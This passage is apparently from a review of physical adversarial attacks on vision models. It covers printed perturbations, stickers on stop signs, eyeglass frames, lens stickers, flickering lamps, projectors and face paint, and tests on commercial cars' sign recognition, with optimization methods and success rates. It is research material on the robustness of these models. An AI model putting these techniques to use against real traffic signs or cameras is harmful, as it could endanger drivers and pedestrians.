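Patches have no clear advantage when the attacker knows little about the model. Universal global changes often carried over to other networks, while optimized patches with a chosen target almost never did. No experiment described here tests both on the same networks with the same goal and matched budgets, so part of that gap may exist because patches are usually given a harder task. An attacker who sees only the model's output labels can still carry out either type of attack. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020)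 shows this for global changes that also have to work on any picture.

A patch whose content is fixed in advance gives an attacker with little access a shorter search. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) used ordinary shop-bought stickers unchanged and searched only for the position and angle on a face, using the recognizer's scores. When they tried every permitted position for one sticker, the successful positions formed clusters on more than 96% of the faces where at least one position worked, so an attacker who finds a near miss can search nearby. A global attacker has no comparable shortcut, because a faint change to every pixel has no ready-made content and no position to choose.

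## Printed, worn and projected attacks in laboratory and road trials

Nearly every attacker described so far edits the image file directly. An attacker who works with paper, paint or light has to get the pattern through a printer, the air and a camera to the classifier. Each stage alters the pattern, and one that erases a faint change may have little effect on a strong one.

### From the computed pattern to the camera's picture

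Printers and cameras set a lower limit on the size of a usable change. A printer can only approximate the requested shade because it mixes a limited set of colours, and a camera sensor adds random noise. If these errors come to about 3% of the brightness range, they are as large as a change of 8/255. A patch with adjacent black and white areas keeps nearly all its contrast under the same errors.

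Distance removes fine detail. Suppose a road sign fills 200 × 200 pixels of a photo taken from 5 metres away. From 20 metres it fills 50 × 50, so each pixel averages what 16 pixels showed at 5 metres. If neighbouring pixels carry independent changes of +8/255 or −8/255, the average of 16 of them is typically about 2/255 in size. Coarse patterns lose much less because their neighbouring pixels change in the same direction.

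Blur, noise and file compression do similar damage. Kurakin and colleagues simulated such effects one at a time on 1,000 pictures altered by up to 16/255. Against attacks that take many small steps, these three effects restored the correct label in as many as 80% to 90% of cases. Changes in brightness and contrast restored it in under 5% of cases for two of the three attacks tested and under 20% for the third. This is probably because they strengthen or weaken the whole pattern without changing its shape.

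Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that an attacker cannot repaint what lies behind a road sign, and that the view behind it changes as the camera moves. An attacker can therefore change every pixel of the camera's picture only by controlling everything in view, for example by holding up a printed photograph, or by tampering with the camera itself.

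The main difficulties for patches are geometric. A flat patch looks half as wide from 60 degrees to the side and covers a quarter of the area at twice the distance. If the classifier receives the whole scene, the patch's share of the picture shrinks too. If another program first crops the picture to the sign, a patch on the sign keeps its share and loses only detail. The high-contrast patches that Karmon's group made for single pictures stopped working when shifted by one pixel, so strong contrast alone does not make a patch robust.

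### Printed photographs with faint changes

Kurakin and colleagues printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures, which Inception v3 classified. The test includes errors from the printer, lighting and sensor, but hardly any variation in distance or angle.

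Their measure of the damage is the destruction rate:

d = Σₖ C(xₖ)·(1 − C(x′ₖ))·C(T(x′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(xₖ)·(1 − C(x′ₖ))

Here xₖ is an original picture, x′ₖ is its altered version and T stands for printing and photographing. C is 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of pictures on which the attack worked in digital form, meaning the classifier labels the original correctly and the altered file incorrectly. The numerator is the number of these whose altered version regains the correct label after being printed and photographed. If an attack works on 50 files and 20 of them regain the correct label, the destruction rate is 40%.

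They compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that repeat it in steps of 1/255. The basic iterative method pushes the picture away from its correct label, and the least-likely-class method pushes it towards the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. Each test used 102 pictures. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for randomly chosen pictures. The second is for pictures that the attacker selected because the classifier labelled the original correctly and gave the altered file a wrong label with at least 80% confidence.

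| Attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 61.1% / 49.5% | 46.7% / 32.4% | 33.3% / 14.6% | 12.5% / 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 71.7% / 80.8% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 40.4% / 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 82.1% / 93.1% | 90.3% / 91.9% | 86.3% / 88.9% | 72.2% / 87.5% |

The fast method, the simplest of the attacks, survived best. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that this is because the iterative attacks depend on fine adjustments between pixels, which printing destroys. The iterative attacks also often change a pixel value by less than the permitted limit, whereas the fast method changes every value by the full ε. The second set of figures supports the explanation. Selecting the pictures with the most confident wrong answers helped the fast method but made both iterative attacks more fragile, as one would expect if their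 high confidence came from the fine adjustments.

Printing and photographing the images reversed which attack was more effective. With ε at 16/255 and randomly chosen pictures, the classifier correctly labeled 1.0% of the files altered by the least-likely-class method and 36.3% of those altered by the fast method. For photographs of the prints, accuracy was 60.0% with the least-likely-class method and 36.4% with the fast method.

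The destruction rate counts only whether the correct label returns, so it does not measure how often a printed picture still produced the label that the least-likely-class attack was aiming for. It also ignores errors that the camera causes without any attack. Comparing altered prints with clean ones corrects for those errors. At 16/255, the classifier correctly labelled 79.8% of photographed clean prints and 36.4% of those altered by the fast method. For the least-likely-class method at 4/255, the figures were 76.8% and 75.8%, so almost none of the attack's effect remained.

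In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested printed attacks at different distances. They altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a car's view of a full-sized sign from a few metres. They tested YOLO, an object detector. A detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it, while a classifier labels the entire picture. They made large changes, with ε set to 51/255 for the fast method, because they wanted to show that even a strong attack would fail.

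The detector found signs altered by the iterative attack 45% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. The other two attacks made for the detector had no effect at 1.5 metres. In a separate trial, Lu and colleagues fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely missed the altered signs, and its only odd output was a sports ball in two frames.

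One attack grew stronger with distance. Lu and colleagues also used the fast method to alter 30 signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, then tested the prints on the detector. The detector found these signs 70% as often as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that the patterns made for the classifier were coarser and so more visible from further away. This exception rests on very few signs, because at 1.5 metres the detector found only about nine of the 30 clean signs and about two of the altered ones.

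Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from the failures. The detector missed most clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the test provides little evidence about signs it detects well. The attackers also computed each pattern for one fixed picture, without allowing for changes in the view. Lu and colleagues showed that attacks computed without regard to distance usually fail when the distance changes. They left open whether someone could design a single pattern that works at many distances and angles.

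### Optimizing through the printer

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, an Intel study by Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), shows how much preparation can improve the faint change. The method includes the real printer and camera in the optimization. If d stands for everything that printing, photographing and cropping do to a picture, the classifier receives d(x + δ). The method works around the fact that nobody can compute a gradient through d.

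1. Print the current altered picture, photograph it and crop the photograph.
2. Feed the photograph to the classifier and compute the gradient of the error with respect to the photograph's pixels.
3. Apply the sign of that gradient to the digital file, as if the file and the photograph were the same picture.
4. Trim the change to the permitted ε, print again and repeat.

The third step is an approximation, but a good one for this purpose. Attacks of this type use only the gradient's sign, which should be right even where its size is wrong, because brightening a pixel in the file brightens the matching spot in the photograph. Engineers call this technique a straight-through estimator.

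Xu and colleagues tested printed attacks on six ImageNet pictures, using a ResNet-50 classifier, a colour laser printer and a phone. The classifier got five of the six clean pictures right, both as files and as photographs. After an ordinary 12-step attack at 4/255, it got none right as files but three right once they were printed. With the printer in the loop, the same attack left it with none right in print at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and two right at 2/255.

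The study used only six pictures and makes strong assumptions. The attacker has the classifier's weights and controls the whole printed picture, including the background, which amounts to showing the camera a doctored photograph rather than altering a real object. The attacker also has to print and photograph the picture at every step, so the study needed 113 sheets of paper. The result is adjusted to one printer, one phone and a nearly straight view, and Xu and colleagues leave robustness to other conditions to future work. Even under these conditions, imperfect cropping weakened the attack, because the method needs the pixels of the file and the photograph to line up.

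Even so, the experiment shows that printing does not erase every change of 4/255. Kurakin and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the printer, and they described their success rates as a lower bound on what a better-prepared attacker could achieve.

### Expectation over transformation

Attackers usually prepare for an unknown view with expectation over transformation, the method Brown's group used to make its universal patch. They fit the change δ to many simulated views, each with a random combination of effects such as rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness changes or added noise. At every step, they compute a gradient for each view in a new batch and move δ along the average. A detail that helps in one view and hurts in another tends to cancel out of the average, so the optimization favours shapes and colours that work in most views.

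A change that has to work across many views generally needs to be larger than one made for a single view. Patches can accommodate this because their pixels may already take any value. For faint changes, the larger size conflicts with the aim of staying invisible, and Xu and colleagues give this as a reason why earlier physical attacks gave up small limits on ε.

The method can nevertheless spread a fairly subtle change over a whole object. Brown and colleagues cite a 3D-printed turtle by Athalye's group that classifiers took for a rifle at different angles and sizes. This attack falls between the two threat models, since the attacker alters the object's entire surface but nothing around it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, were more critical of an earlier picture of a cat from the same line of work. They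 accept that most observers would see nothing wrong with the version made for many sizes, but say that the version made for many sizes and orientations had obvious flaws.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues used the same idea to attack real road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the pattern δ that minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ], averaged over views xᵢ.

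The last term is the error of the classifier f relative to the attacker's chosen label y*. The views xᵢ include real photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and versions that the program crops, distorts or brightens. Eykholt and colleagues took real photographs because they expected simulated transformations to miss some physical effects. Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign in each view, for example by rotating the pattern when the sign appears rotated.

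The mask M marks where stickers may go. To choose its position, Eykholt and colleagues first computed an attack over the whole surface of the sign, with an L1 norm penalty that concentrates the change in the few places where the classifier is most sensitive. They then put the mask there and computed the pattern again. In some versions they shaped the mask like graffiti, expecting people to ignore it. The first term of the formula, weighted by λ, keeps the change inside the mask small.

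NPS is the non-printability score, a penalty that Sharif's group devised for the eyeglass frames:

NPS = Σ over colours c in the pattern of Π over printable colours c′ of |c − c′|.

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies the distances between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. A single distance close to zero brings the product close to zero, so the penalty is small if the colour is near any printable one and large if it is far from all of them.

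Eykholt and colleagues built two small classifiers. LISA-CNN sorts American signs into 17 types with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, reaches 95.7%. The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the road test, they filmed it with a phone on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of photographs and frames that received the attacker's chosen label.

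| Attack | Classifier | Chosen label | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with a faint change over the whole stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-shaped stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
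| Poster of a right-turn sign with a changed arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |
| Sticker on a microwave oven | Inception v3 | Phone | 90% | – |
| Sticker on a coffee mug | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 71.4% | – |

Both classifiers had almost always recognized the unaltered stop sign, so the stickers caused the errors. The poster in the first row is the most relevant to comparing faint and local changes, because it covers the whole sign with a subtle change and still worked at every distance and angle tested. Lu's altered signs had failed at a distance despite much larger changes. The most likely reasons for the difference are that RP2 optimizes for many views and that its target was a small classifier given tightly cropped pictures.

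The "100% of lab images" figure covers only 15 photographs, and the classifier misclassified some of them by a small margin. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, for example, it gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30. The road test was limited to a straight track, low speeds and two recordings per sign. The attackers had trained both road-sign classifiers themselves, so they had the weights, and they did not test the stickers on a model whose weights they lacked.

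They also cropped every picture by hand before classifying it, and Lu and colleagues objected mainly to this. A sign cropped closely and enlarged to a standard size looks much the same from every distance, apart from lost detail. A detector places its boxes much less accurately than a person crops. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker study, and both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones.

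The objection is partly right, since the close crop explains some of the success, but far from all of it. Eykholt and colleagues later repeated the test of the black and white stickers with somewhat random crops that still contained most of the sign. LISA-CNN gave the chosen label in 70% of pictures and some wrong label in 90%, while GTSRB-CNN did so in 60% and 100%. The detector results show only that stickers made for two small classifiers failed to transfer to two large detectors. Eykholt and colleagues report making stickers that work against YOLO, a detector, with an improved version of RP2.

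### Eyeglass frames and a printed toaster

The eyeglass frames of Sharif's group avoid several of these problems. Frames always sit at the same place on the face, and a face recognizer normally finds, crops and straightens the face before identifying it, so distance and small rotations matter less than they do for a road sign. The printer and the camera can still alter the pattern. According to Xu and colleagues, Sharif's group dealt with this by restricting the pattern to printable colours, calibrating the printer's colours by hand and penalizing total variation, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty produces smooth patches of colour, which a camera can capture more reliably than sharp speckles.

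The printed frames fooled face recognition systems, but the test conditions were easy. Eykholt and colleagues note that pose, distance and lighting varied little, and Lu and colleagues point out that the photographs were taken from a short distance, with only one for each image. Brown and colleagues observe that each pair of frames suits only the face it was made for. Conditions might be similarly steady for an attacker at a passport gate or a door camera, but they would not be for someone walking past a street camera.

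An attacker can use Brown's printed patch without knowing the scene, but the evidence that it works physically is weaker. Brown and colleagues printed the patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana and a notebook. The VGG16 classifier classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence without the patch and as "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. The photographs and accompanying video show that the attack can work, but the paper gives no physical success rate. VGG16 was also one of the five networks used to make the patch.

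Brown and colleagues advise readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, a narrower range than one might expect from a "universal patch". They did not optimize the colours for printing, which they mention as a possible reason the patch worked less well on a phone app they had not trained it for.

### Stickers on the lens, flickering lamps and projectors

Some attackers change the camera or the light instead of the object. These attacks fit neither threat model neatly, because they can affect much of the picture without any access to the image file.

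A translucent sticker on the camera lens is the simplest example. Its dots appear in the picture as see-through blots, blurred because the camera cannot focus so close. The attacker can choose the position, size and colour of a few blots but cannot draw fine patterns. The blots keep the same position and size in every picture, so the object's distance and viewing angle, the main obstacles for a patch on a sign, hardly affect them. The attacker needs the classifier's weights or a substitute model to compute the dots, and must reach the camera once to attach the sticker, which then affects every picture the camera takes.

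The second attack uses a lamp. Many cheap cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture one row at a time. Suppose the camera takes 20 milliseconds to record all the rows, and a lamp shining on the object flickers 500 times a second. The lamp goes through ten cycles during one picture and leaves ten bright and ten dark bands across it. People see steady light because the flicker is far too fast for the eye. The attacker can shape the bands by varying the lamp's brightness and colour within each cycle.

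This attacker must control a light that falls on the object but does not need to touch the object or the camera. However, each row must collect light for less than one cycle (2 milliseconds in this example), or the bands blur together. Cameras use such short exposures mainly in bright surroundings, where other light overpowers the lamp. The attacker also does not know when the camera will start a picture, so the pattern has to work wherever the bands fall.

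Projectors give finer control over the pattern. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes *ProjAttacker*, a method that casts a computed mask of light onto a person's face. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of patches on the edges of traffic signs, lists projectors, lasers, neon light and reflected light among the attacks on such signs. The attacker can work from a distance and leaves no trace after switching off the light, but needs a clear line of sight to the target, suitable equipment and the right lighting.

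The effect of a projected attack depends on the ambient light. A 3,000-lumen projector that fills one square metre adds roughly 3,000 lux. In an office lit at 500 lux, the projected pattern dominates the camera image. In direct sunlight of about 100,000 lux, it adds 3%, which is closer to a faint change than to a patch. A projector also cannot darken a white surface, because it only adds light. Shadows can, but Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, note that they are difficult to produce on a cloudy day.

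### How well simulation predicts the printed result

Physical trials are slow, so many studies paste the pattern into photographs by computer and use the results to predict how the attack would perform physically. The 2025 and 2026 trials described here tested such predictions for patches and face paint. None of them printed images with a faint change to every pixel. The main evidence on printed changes of that kind is still the small experiments by Kurakin's and Xu's groups.

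Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, made the most detailed comparison for a classifier. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each scene from about 305 positions. The attackers had the weights of the classifier, a vision transformer, and tried to make it give one chosen wrong label. Yuan and Zhang also predicted the results for the same camera positions in two ways. The first method, used in most studies, distorts the flat patch to match the view and pastes it into the picture. The second attaches the patch to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, built from ordinary photographs, and renders the result.

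| Distance | Angle from straight on | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
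| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All photographs | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Averaged over all photographs, the pasted patch's success rate was only 6.5 percentage points higher than the printed patch's, but at some camera positions the two differed widely, in both directions. From close up and far to the side, the pasted patch succeeded in 60% of cases and the printed one almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that a pasted patch still looks much as it does from the front, while a real patch on a surface becomes narrow or partly disappears. At 3 metres or more, the pasted patch did worse than the printed one.

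The angle alone cannot explain the failure at close range, because the printed patch did better than average at similar angles from 1 to 3 metres away. The mix of objects may differ between the rows. The reconstruction was accurate up to 3 metres but overestimated the patch's success at longer distances, probably because the object fills fewer pixels there and small errors in the model matter more.

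Yuan and Zhang then used reconstructed scenes to test which precautions help a patch. Without expectation over transformation, a patch made for one view worked from almost no other view. Most of the benefit came from simulating changes of position, size and perspective, and simulating only blur, noise and compression gave almost none. The penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes made little difference to where the patch worked, but the test could not show the main benefit of printable colours because the rendered patches were never printed.

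Such findings give reason to doubt studies that only paste the attack into digital images. Etim and Szefer looked for black or white stickers that would work at the same position on any road sign, and found some that made LISA-CNN misclassify signs with high confidence. They pasted the stickers into Street View pictures of three signs and never printed them, partly because altering real signs could be dangerous or illegal. They also chose the best position using the same three pictures on which they report success. The results suggest stickers and positions to try in a physical trial, but they don't show how distance, angle or light would affect the attack.

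In a trial with face paint, the patterns gave much less protection than forecast. Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted patterns that anyone could paint on in a few minutes to protect themselves from face recognition. They limited the designs to stripes and chevrons, and optimized the width, angle and colours. An image generator then added the patterns to photographs of 32 people. For the physical test, they painted three patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, including some without paint. The ten recognition systems in the study decide whether two photographs show the same person, a slightly different task from choosing a label.

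| Pattern | Mean accuracy on generated pictures | Mean accuracy on painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best striped pattern with a limited range of colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Best pattern with any colours (chevrons) | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly but greatly exaggerated the differences between them. The chevrons, optimized on a system called TransFace, reduced its accuracy to 49.7% on generated pictures but only to 90.7% on painted faces. Two older systems remained vulnerable on real faces, with accuracies of 48.7% and 55.3%.

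Paint may not be the only reason for the gap. The volunteers sat for sharp photographs in steady light on the same day, and without paint the systems were right 99.5% of the time. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the patterns lowered the systems' similarity scores for two photographs of the same person, but often not by enough to change the answer. The same paint might cause more errors in poor photographs or in a search through millions of faces.

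Even the ranking of attacks can change between digital and physical tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide parked and moving cars from a YOLO detector that viewed them from 40 to 60 metres above. They compared a large patch on the roof with long strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5%, and the roof patch lowered it by 72.6%. The roof patch worked better when printed. In two comparisons on parked cars in sunlight, it left 25% and 29% of the original confidence, while the strips left 43% and 75%. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible from above.

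The effect of the roof patch also varied considerably with conditions. In a car park, it reduced the detector's confidence to 21% of its original level in the shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in the sun. Woo and Lee had tried to prepare for such variation by adding simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light to the optimization. They conclude that this did not help, because it made the patch less effective at reducing confidence in the digital tests. But their results show that whether it helped depends on the attacker's measure of success. On pictures without simulated weather, including weather in the optimization lowered the detector's average precision with the roof patch from 6.0% to 4.1%.

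## Tests on commercial products

Most of the researchers who printed, painted or projected their attacks chose the target model themselves, and many had its weights. Companies that sell cars or surveillance cameras usually publish neither the model nor the software around it, so a tester, like an outside attacker, sees only what the product displays or records. Products that read road signs or register passing cars must also find the object in the scene before they can label it. Most of the tests below therefore involve object detection and are used here in place of tests on classifiers alone.

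### What surrounds the classifier

A car with traffic sign recognition has a camera behind the windscreen that takes perhaps 20 pictures a second. Software looks for signs in each picture and labels them, and further rules decide what the driver sees. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that three recent car models displayed a new speed limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, because the limit does not apply before that point. An attack can therefore change the label in many pictures without changing what the dashboard shows.

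Surveillance cameras have similar layers. Hackers took down a roadside camera made by Flock Safety, which sells licence plate readers, and copied the camera's data. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) relays what Wired and 404 Media found in the data. When something moves into view, the camera takes about 28 to 100 photographs at different exposures. Its software finds vehicles, people and plates and crops the pictures, then the company's servers read the plate and identify the vehicle. An attacker therefore has to defeat the camera's software to keep a car from being noticed, or the software on the servers to have it mistaken for another make.

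The camera also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. In one video it cropped a flag patch on a motorcycle's saddlebag as if it were a license plate. A fair test of an attack on such a product therefore has to include runs with an unaltered object.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Wang's group borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, 2023 Toyota Camry, 2023 Nissan Sentra, 2023 Mazda CX-30 and 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four, and call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both, which gives five pairs of car and sign type.

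Wang and colleagues tried three published sticker attacks that had already worked on models they were not made for. One was the detector version of RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the other two were later methods called SIB and FTE. All three were meant to stop the car from detecting the sign at all. None had publicly released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. In tests that followed the original set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did better (84.5% against 60.5%). Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

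The team computed the stickers using two freely available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as substitute models, then tested whether the attacks transferred to the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of three methods, two substitute models and five pairs of car and sign. For each combination, they put the sign on the empty roof of a parking structure on a sunny afternoon and drove towards it three times at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

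| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successes were RP2 stickers made with Faster R-CNN as the substitute model and SIB stickers made with YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from the car C2 in all three runs, but each method failed on C2 when the team used the other substitute. FTE failed in every test, although it had the best published record, including a success on an unnamed commercial car.

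The 51.6% and the 6.67% measure slightly different things. Most results in the original papers are counts of pictures in which a research model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, which is a harder test for the attacker.

With only three runs per combination, the result for any single combination is also uncertain. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three runs about 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 37% would succeed in all three equally often. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 failed drives, so it is very unlikely that many of these attacks work often.

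The number of cars the result covers is harder to determine. Wang and colleagues estimate that it applies to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes the sales of all five candidate brands, one of which they did not test, and it assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system. Excluding only the untested brand lowers the estimate to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. They reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer, which may have changed the software since.

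### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

To explain the failures, Wang's group parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 reacted every time as if the sign were still there. C2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed the sign's location, and all three displayed the speed limit after passing the location of the speed limit sign. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its position for as long as the driver might need them. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorization.

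If a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could otherwise detect it, while an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once.

Suppose the car has ten chances to detect the sign, and the attack works at each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Hiding a sign requires the attack to work all ten times, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Faking a sign requires it to work only once, which has probability 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or nearly 100%. An attack that works with probability only 0.2 at each chance would fake a sign on about 89% of drives and almost never hide one.

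The calculation treats the ten outcomes as independent, which is a simplification. A sticker that works from 20 metres will probably also work from 19, and the same sunlight falls on it in both pictures. If all ten outcomes always agreed, hiding and faking would each succeed 90% of the time. Real cases lie between these extremes, so faking still succeeds more often than hiding, but by less than the calculation suggests.

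Wang and colleagues build the same reasoning into a formula. If a car can detect a sign over a distance d, drives at speed v and needs a time t to store a detection, it has about m = d/(v·t) chances. For an attack with the same success rate f throughout, the probabilities are

hiding: fᵐ

faking: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The full version of the formula uses a separate rate for each stretch of road. Under the formula, hiding is also less likely to succeed when the car moves slowly. Take a detection distance of 30 metres, a storage time of half a second and f = 0.9. At 30 miles per hour the car has about 4.5 chances and hiding succeeds 62% of the time. At 5 miles per hour, the speed used in the experiment on the parking roof, it has about 27 chances and hiding succeeds 6% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because at low speed each view is nearly the same as the last. But driving slowly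 for safety may have made the stickers look less effective than they would be on a road.

The group then reprinted the three attacks and measured how often research detectors missed the stop sign outdoors, over 30 metres. They used the formula to convert these rates into the chance that an attack would hide the sign for a whole approach, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of up to one second.

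| Attack | Pictures with the sign hidden, weights known | Whole approach, weights known | Pictures with the sign hidden, transfer | Whole approach, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack fails over a whole approach if it works poorly at any one range of distances. With the weights known, RP2 hid the sign in almost every picture taken from 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of those from 5 to 10 metres. This helps to explain the odd result that RP2 and FTE do better over a whole approach as transfer attacks than with the weights known. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors, while the white-box figures come from a single detector for each attack, so one weak range affects the white-box figures more.

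By the same calculation, making a detector report a stop sign where there is none looks much easier than hiding a real one. The version of SIB that does this fooled the detectors in fewer pictures than the hiding version, but its calculated success over a whole approach was higher. With the weights known, it was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding, and in transfer it was 64.2%, compared with 12.4%. Wang and colleagues did not try to fake signs on the four cars, so these figures are predictions from research detectors.

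Memory for signs explains only part of the rooftop results. C1 showed no such memory and still resisted every attack, while C2 had it and was the only car that failed. The scoring rule may explain some of C1's resistance. It apparently counted a stop sign as displayed if the car showed it at any time before passing, so an attack on C1 also had to work the whole time. Wang and colleagues suggest other possible causes for C2's weakness, such as a detector tuned to avoid false alarms or an older model design, but nobody outside the company can check them.

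The attack closest to image classification makes the car mistake one sign for another. The effect of memory on this attack depends on which label the car is designed to keep. If it keeps the first, the attack has to succeed while the sign is still far away and small in the picture. If later labels replace earlier ones, a speed-limit attack has to succeed at the last moment, when the sign is large and clear. Wang and colleagues left this case for later work.

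### Altered speed limits on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs to try to make a production car read the wrong limit. Although they worked in the automotive security unit of Harman, a car electronics maker, they had no access to the car's sign-recognition model.

The attack could change the whole face of the sign but nothing around it. The method penalizes large changes but sets no fixed limit ε, so it falls between the two threat models. Very small changes risked disappearing when the team enlarged the pattern to full size, so the team had to use fairly strong ones. They allowed only shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage on a black and white sign.

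Morgulis and colleagues trained their own two classifiers on German speed signs and attacked these classifiers using expectation over transformation, with a fresh set of random views at every step. They expected fewer than 5% of the resulting signs to work on the car. Printing hundreds of full-sized signs to find the ones that worked would have been expensive, so they added a screening step.

1. They displayed each altered sign on a television and photographed it from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees, along with the clean version.
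2. They gave the photographs to a classifier that had played no part in making the signs.
3. They scored each sign by how often this classifier misread it, counting only the positions from which it had read the clean sign correctly.

Of about 1,500 candidates, roughly 100 scored above 0.9. The team chose the final set from these by hand, for high scores and a range of visibility, and printed the signs. They put them up around a test track in the Negev desert, mixed with clean ones, and drove the car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap.

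That share covers only signs that had already passed a strict selection, so it does not measure how often an arbitrary altered sign would work. An attacker can select signs in the same way, since only one has to work. But signs that had fooled the stand-in classifier from more than 90% of positions still failed on the car more often than not. Success against the stand-in, even through a real camera, was therefore a poor predictor of success against the product.

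The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, and Morgulis and colleagues counted this as a success although they could not find the cause. They counted it as a failure when the car did not react to a sign at all. Wang's group, which aimed to hide signs, would have counted that as a success, so the 40% and the 6.67% measure different things. Morgulis's team also screened a large pool of candidates for a single car, while the parking-roof test used one sign for each combination of method, substitute and sign type, without adjusting it to the car.

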